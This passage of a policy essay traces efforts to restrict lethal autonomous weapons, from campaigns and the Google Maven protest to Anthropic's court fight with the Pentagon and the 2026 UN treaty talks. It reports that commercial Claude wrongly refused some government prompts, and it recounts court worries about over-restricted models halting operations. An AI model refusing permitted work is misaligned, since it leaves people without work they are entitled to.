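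AI researchers helped to fill this gap because they could say with some authority what would soon be possible. Max Tegmark drew on that authority in 2015 when he told a reporter that the people building the technology "don't want anything to do with this". The researchers' authority was greatest on feasibility. They had no special knowledge of whether rival governments would keep a treaty, although the argument in their letter also depended on that.

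The Future of Life Institute also brought money, some of it from wealthy people in technology, and could reach the public in a way ICRAC never could. It later supported the Institute for Security and Technology's survey and the Federation of American Scientists' meetings on nuclear command. So some of the best evidence that security experts share the campaigners' worries comes from projects a campaigning organisation helped fund. That is a reason to want similar surveys from people with no stake in the result, though it doesn't make this survey's answers false.

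The partners disagreed about how to get attention. Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) reported the launch with some unease, noting that the words "killer robots" evoked science fiction and that AI researchers were tired of hearing about the idea from friends. That year, Altmann and colleagues warned that anyone writing about these weapons should be very careful with ideas from science fiction, to avoid mistaking popular images for the real thing. The coalition had already chosen its name, and the film *Slaughterbots* later did the opposite of what Altmann's group advised. The name and the film probably won the campaign more supporters than a more careful approach would have, but they made it easier for officials to treat the subject as fantasy.

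The groups disagreed more deeply about military AI that doesn't fire anything. The 2015 signatories wrote that AI could make battlefields safer in many ways, while some rights advocates see targeting programs as part of the same problem as autonomous weapons. When governments discussed military AI at the UN in June 2026, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked for strong rules against "the automation of violence", which covers much more than weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. As the campaign's demands widen, fewer AI researchers are likely to support all of them.

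### Whether the agreement or the campaign came first

The founders' account suggests that there was some agreement before the groups began working together. ICRAC's four founders had reached similar conclusions separately, in different disciplines, and Moyes already shared many of their concerns when he contacted them. Human Rights Watch seems to have taken a slightly different route. It went to ICRAC to work out how a problem others had raised related to the law it specialised in.

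These are participants' recollections, and participants tend to give themselves credit. Altmann and colleagues wrote that the debate "shifted into a new gear" after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* and the Pentagon issued its directive a few days later. Officials must have started drafting the directive some time before the report appeared, so the spread of drones may have prompted both. Sharkey's claim that ICRAC had fulfilled the first part of its mission is accurate in that governments did start talking, but they might have done so without ICRAC.

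The campaigns probably did more to spread reasons for concern than to create the concern. A week after the 2015 letter, Asaro, whose work had been about the duty not to delegate killing, wrote an essay that Scientific American published as *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. (An editor may have chosen the headline.) In November 2026 Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called autonomous weapons "potentially catastrophic", and an Amnesty official warned of "devastating consequences for humanity". Rights advocates relied less on such language in 2012. Working with catastrophic-risk researchers may have encouraged it, but rights advocates might have adopted it anyway after several years of public alarm about AI.

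The campaigns also made the agreement look broader than it was. People who preferred codes of conduct or thought existing law was enough did not sign the campaigns' statements. Scharre and Horowitz both take the danger of escalation seriously, but neither belongs to the movement for a ban. Signing is also weak evidence of how high someone ranks a hazard. About 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed the 2015 letter, yet weapons hardly came up when University College London later asked AI researchers to describe their worries.

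### Refusals at Google

Some of the people who could build military AI tried to stop their employers from doing so. In 2018 the press revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from surveillance drones. About 4,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, demanding that the company never build "warfare technology", and several resigned.

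People decided what to do with Maven's results, so it was not an autonomous weapon, and the employees were asking for far more than the 2015 letter had. ICRAC supported them with an open letter from academics, who argued that software for finding people in drone footage was a short step from drones that killed automatically. It was one of the few times scholars of robot weapons campaigned directly against decision support.

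Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas. The Pentagon lost one supplier because of the protest, while other companies carried on with Maven, which grew into the Maven Smart System.

In February 2025 Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, citing global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Hassabis had signed both the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge. Both concern autonomous weapons, while the promise Google dropped covered weapons of every kind, so he did not necessarily break either one. The reversal shows how easily a company can withdraw a limit that nobody else can enforce.

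### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A year later the Pentagon tried to make another company, Anthropic, drop its limits on military use. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

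In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Those uses could include autonomous weapons, because no treaty bans them and the Pentagon's own directive permits them after a review. Anthropic was trying to write into a contract a limit that campaigners had been unable to get into law.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. He told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. This objection is much weaker than the argument from dignity because better technology could remove it. On surveillance, the company argued that AI allowed things that existing law had not been written to address. In an essay that January, Amodei also asked for "bright red lines" on both subjects to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", a fear similar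 to that of researchers who worry about robot armies and coups.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

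Amodei replied publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the department's request. On 27 February President Trump accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so it sued in two courts.

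| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Claude's restrictions could disrupt its work |
| Effect | Struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban | Left the other designation in force for Pentagon work |

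Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude through a "backdoor" once the military was using it, then backed away from the claim. No one disputed that Anthropic had no such access. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

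*Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the appeals judges in the other case wrote that they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". They read the law as applying to a supplier's actions regardless of its motives. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks it considered authorised and necessary. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* (The Straits Times) quotes his concern that "overly constrained" models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Government) reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

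The technical facts partly support each side. Once the military had Claude, Anthropic couldn't enforce its terms or directly see how the military used it. But the company trains its models to refuse some requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A future military version could refuse in the same way, by design or by accident. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by testing each version before using it, but no test would eliminate it.

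The best argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to make easier, but less reason to punish a company that has said no.

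Anthropic's supporters were an unusual mixture. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges and several technology trade associations. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology also backed the company in their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026). Not all of these supporters should be counted as opponents of autonomous weapons. A trade association can worry about how the government treats its suppliers, and a free-speech group about retaliation, without having a view on who should choose a target. The employees' brief is more relevant because their employers compete directly with Anthropic and stood to gain from its exclusion.

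On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). AFPI urged the court to refuse and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the threats that advanced AI poses to the world (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). The government filed its opposition on 18 November and said the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

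Two days later the request was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Neither court had to decide whether an AI model should ever choose whom to kill. Even if Anthropic wins completely, the Pentagon could still buy a model from a company that doesn't prohibit that use.

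## What governments have agreed

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2014. Unlike a company's terms of use, which bind only its customers, a treaty could bind armies whichever supplier they used. By the end of November 2026, governments had agreed on a working description of the weapons, some general principles and two more years of talks, but had not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

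### How one state can stop the others

The CCW is a framework with separate protocols, each covering a type of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers, or a related problem. A state that joins the convention chooses which protocols to accept. A protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore bind only the states that accepted it.

The parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a proposal to start negotiations, even if the other 127 support it. Under a two-thirds rule, 86 votes would be enough. Consensus also applies to procedural matters, so a state that doesn't want to oppose a treaty publicly can dispute the timetable or who may attend until the meeting ends. It can also demand weaker wording in exchange for not objecting.

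A government that could decline to join a protocol still has a reason to block it, because treaties put some pressure on countries outside them too. Manufacturers, allies and voters learn from a treaty which weapons most governments find unacceptable. Supporters of a treaty have put up with the consensus rule because the CCW includes the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, and a treaty would be worth much more if those countries accepted it.

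### Twelve years of talks

States held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016. The CCW's 2016 Review Conference then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 states endorsed guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for the use of these weapons. The 2021 Review Conference did not agree on a ban and sent the subject back to the experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* attributed the failure to resistance from Russia, the United States and other countries.

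In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This let states draft what a treaty might contain without committing to one. Robert in den Bosch, the group's chair, produced a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was already good enough to start negotiations. A year later 76 states held that view, 70 of them parties to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Those 70 were 55% of the parties, but a majority is not enough to make decisions in the CCW.

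According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report characterises lethal autonomous weapon systems by what they can do. It also affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and would restrict systems that can't comply.

The wording on human control was a modest achievement. In March, American delegates had reportedly objected to the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead. The restrictions add less than they seem to, because the law of war already bars armies from using weapons that can't comply with it. The ICRC had wanted the text to go beyond restating existing duties.

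Several provisions disappeared at the last session, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch lists the deletions, and each one affects some part of the case against these weapons:

| What states removed | What it would have supported |
|---|---|
| References to design and development | Limits on building the weapons as well as using them, which matter most to people worried about arms races and mass killing |
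| References to international law beyond the law of war | Human-rights law, and with it most limits on police use |
| The reference to ethical considerations | The argument from dignity |
| References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, and investigations after an unlawful killing |

The surviving text matches the legal argument about distinction, proportionality and precautions much more closely than any other argument. Human Rights Watch still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

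### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted a protocol negotiated within one year.

Procedure took up much of the week. A dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the meeting on the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters that Russian objections to the rules of procedure later forced the cancellation of some formal sessions (*Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). The conference never did its usual review of how well states were applying the convention and its existing protocols.

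The UN talks were due to end at 6 p.m. on Friday 20 November. According to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a draft circulating that day asked states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", which would have left binding rules for later. As the deadline approached, the Russian and American delegations gathered around the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thoeni. Negotiators then argued over a few words until after 4 a.m.

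Thoeni said some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The parties instead agreed to ask the experts to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. According to A News, it would cover how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement that law. In 2028 the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

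A mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a binding treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty five years later. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, while the autonomous-weapons experts could work for two years and produce a protocol, a code of conduct or nothing. Because they work by consensus, a state that opposes binding rules can object again in 2028, when the recommendation is due.

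Reporters described the result in contradictory ways. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) said that the parties had agreed to open formal negotiations but had not specified a binding outcome. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) said that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Both describe the same mandate, and the second is closer to the wording that states accepted.

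Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", A News reported. She also acknowledged that António Guterres had wanted such an instrument concluded by the end of 2026. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says she suggested the glass could be seen as half full or half empty and urged countries to begin work on Monday.

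The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules. In the same statement, quoted in Spanish by ABC Color, it said that AI systems were showing that they could act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them. This claim is much closer to what catastrophic-risk researchers say than to the legal analysis the organisation usually relies on.

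Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said states had decided it was enough to keep talking, for the fourteenth year, while the weapons enabled atrocities. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The diplomat's assessment seems about right, because the expert group's mandate was ending and the conference could have failed to renew it.

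### Who blocked the treaty

Accounts of the conference differ on who was most responsible for the obstruction. The Associated Press reported that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia but also accused the United States of blocking stronger language. ABC Color named Russia, the United States and Israel as the main source of the deadlock. Reuters wrote that all three opposed binding rules and that Russia's opposition had weakened the result.

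Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks and acted in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's Romanian account of the report, *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. American delegates also said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week. The United States was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

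These accounts are compatible if "blocking" can mean either delaying the conference or opposing binding rules. Russia did most of the visible delaying. The United States and Israel also objected to binding rules but had less need to obstruct, since one objector is enough to prevent agreement. Outsiders can't know what the two countries would have done if Russia had given way. The United States might have accepted a mandate to negotiate, but its recent votes in New York suggest otherwise.

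Other governments also benefited from Russia's conduct and share some of the blame. The Guardian reported that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. It also listed European and NATO states in general, along with Ukraine, China and Iran, as supporting a new protocol or being open to one. The two lists overlap, perhaps because a government can call itself "open" to a protocol while arguing for something weaker.

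Stop Killer Robots objected that campaigners and observers could not attend many of the discussions. Egypt, which has signed but not ratified the convention, was among the states without a vote, and on the last day its delegation shouted at the president over the exclusion of non-members.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Austria has led a series of resolutions on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly can't impose a treaty, but it decides by vote, so a few objectors can't block a resolution. Each resolution goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, and then to the full Assembly.

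| Year | Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | 163 for | Normally votes in December |

The 2026 figure comes from the Red Cross, which cited the October committee vote in its appeal after the Geneva conference. It is best compared with other committee votes, since attendance can change a lot between the committee and the full Assembly. The drop from 164 to 156 votes in favour is also partly due to attendance. In 2023, 177 states took part in the committee vote, compared with 169 in 2025, and the share in favour was between 91% and 93% each year, so support was about as broad in 2025 as in 2023.

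Some important states changed their positions. The United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but against the one in 2025. Israel moved from abstaining to voting against in 2025. North Korea abstained in 2023 and voted against in 2024, while India voted against in 2023 and abstained in 2024. Russia voted against every resolution from 2023 to 2025.

The American reversal followed Trump's return to office, but the resolutions had also become more demanding. The first mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, the second set up consultations in New York, and the third anticipated negotiations. A government could support a report on the subject while opposing a treaty, so the earlier American votes may have been less of a commitment than they seemed.

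This also explains why estimates of support for a treaty vary so widely. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that were ready to negotiate on the experts' text in September. Reuters reported in November that around 100 wanted binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots said more than 95 had expressed support for a treaty during the conference. The 163 voted for a resolution, which commits a government to very little. A News quotes the ICRC as treating that vote as a call to negotiate an instrument, but some of the 163 would presumably prefer a non-binding one.

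### Promises about nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons fall outside the CCW, and the governments that own them have dealt with AI in nuclear command mostly through their own statements. In a 2022 joint paper for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons.

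On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such understanding between the American and Chinese leaders, and it brought in a country outside the Western alliance. It was narrower than the 2022 promise because it mentioned only the decision itself. The three allies had also covered the actions that inform a decision, which would include warning and assessment, where AI is likely to spread first.

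Even the broader promise doesn't specify how much involvement is enough, and no government proposed a way to check that the others were keeping their word.

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, although three of them had already promised in writing to keep launch decisions under human control. They may have objected to other parts of the text, or to the Assembly discussing their command systems at all, so their votes don't show that they oppose human control. The votes do suggest that they would rather interpret the promise themselves than let other states define what it requires.

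The resolution also drew much less support than the ones on autonomous weapons, with 118 votes in favour compared with 164 in the same session. Among the American security practitioners surveyed, however, limits on nuclear use had been more popular than limits on autonomous weapons. States seem to agree more easily on nuclear weapons when the text is a single sentence written by the nuclear-armed states.

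### Declarations without obligations

Two other efforts address military AI more broadly, including decision-support systems, which the CCW talks do not cover. One is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. Governments that endorse it say they will review weapons for legality, test systems thoroughly, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and contains no bans.

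The declaration's first version also said that humans should stay in control of nuclear decisions, in nearly the same words as the 2022 promise. The final version, in November 2023, omitted that passage, presumably so that more governments would endorse the declaration. Nearly 60 had done so by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. The Trump administration seems to have made little effort to recruit more. It has also ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, whose approach the declaration largely follows, so by late 2026 it was unclear how closely the United States, the declaration's sponsor, still meant to follow it.

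The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, whose name stands for responsible AI in the military domain, in The Hague the same month. The declarations they produce are voluntary, and fewer governments have signed as the texts have become more specific:

| Summit | Governments that endorsed the main text | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Both endorsed it |
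| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Only the United States endorsed it |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 that attended | Neither endorsed it |

The summits produced declarations sooner than a treaty would have come, and these cover targeting software and training as well as weapons. This partly supports a common argument against a treaty, that governments make faster progress when nothing is binding. But the two countries that matter most dropped out of a text that imposed no obligations, so their resistance must concern more than whether a text is binding.

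The declarations may still have some value, because when officials argue about money or deadlines, they can cite their government's promise to test its software and record how it is used. A treaty could do the same and would also let other states complain of a violation.

### Leaving the CCW

Some campaigners now want to give up on consensus. Magnus Løvold of the Lex International Fund told Reuters on the last day of the conference that the draft mandate seemed designed to trap the talks in a "dysfunctional" process for years. Another campaigner called the CCW a dead end after the 2021 conference.

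In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited governments that wanted a full ban to return and sign one by the end of the following year. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a vote, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. After the CCW's parties failed to agree on negotiations in November 2006, Norway gathered willing states in Oslo three months later, and they adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

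The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed out of both the anti-personnel mine and cluster munition treaties. The bans still had some effect on countries that had not joined. American forces barely used anti-personnel mines for at least two decades after 1997, and the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. But the effect was limited, and in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions from its old stocks to Ukraine.

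States could copy this method for autonomous weapons and would start with more declared supporters than Canada had, but several things would make it harder to succeed.

Britain, France and Germany had all used or stocked the banned weapons before they joined both bans, so the treaties changed what some major armies did. If those governments now prefer a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons, a treaty made without them would mostly bind countries that don't have any. Armies had also come to see mines as old technology they could largely replace, but they expect autonomy to become more useful every year. Even the mine ban lost members once Russia's neighbours thought they might need mines again.

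Governments outside a treaty would also face less pressure to comply. Campaigners against landmines could use photographs to prove that mines had been laid, and could bring survivors to meet ministers. No photograph can prove that a drone chose its own target, so it would be difficult to shame a government for using a weapon that it can plausibly describe as remotely controlled. Manufacturers would be harder to embarrass because many of the parts are civilian.

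Before the November conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) described it as the moment to turn years of discussion into action and identified the General Assembly as a fallback. The Assembly had already served as one for the Arms Trade Treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus. The treaty's supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. It came into force the next year, though Russia and China had abstained and the United States signed but never ratified it.

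Following that precedent, states that want binding rules could spend the next two years helping to write the strongest text they can in Geneva and, if someone blocks it in 2028, take it to the General Assembly in New York. They wouldn't have to choose between the two forums now. But if the objectors expect the text to reach the Assembly whatever they do, they have good reason to weaken it first, as they did in September.
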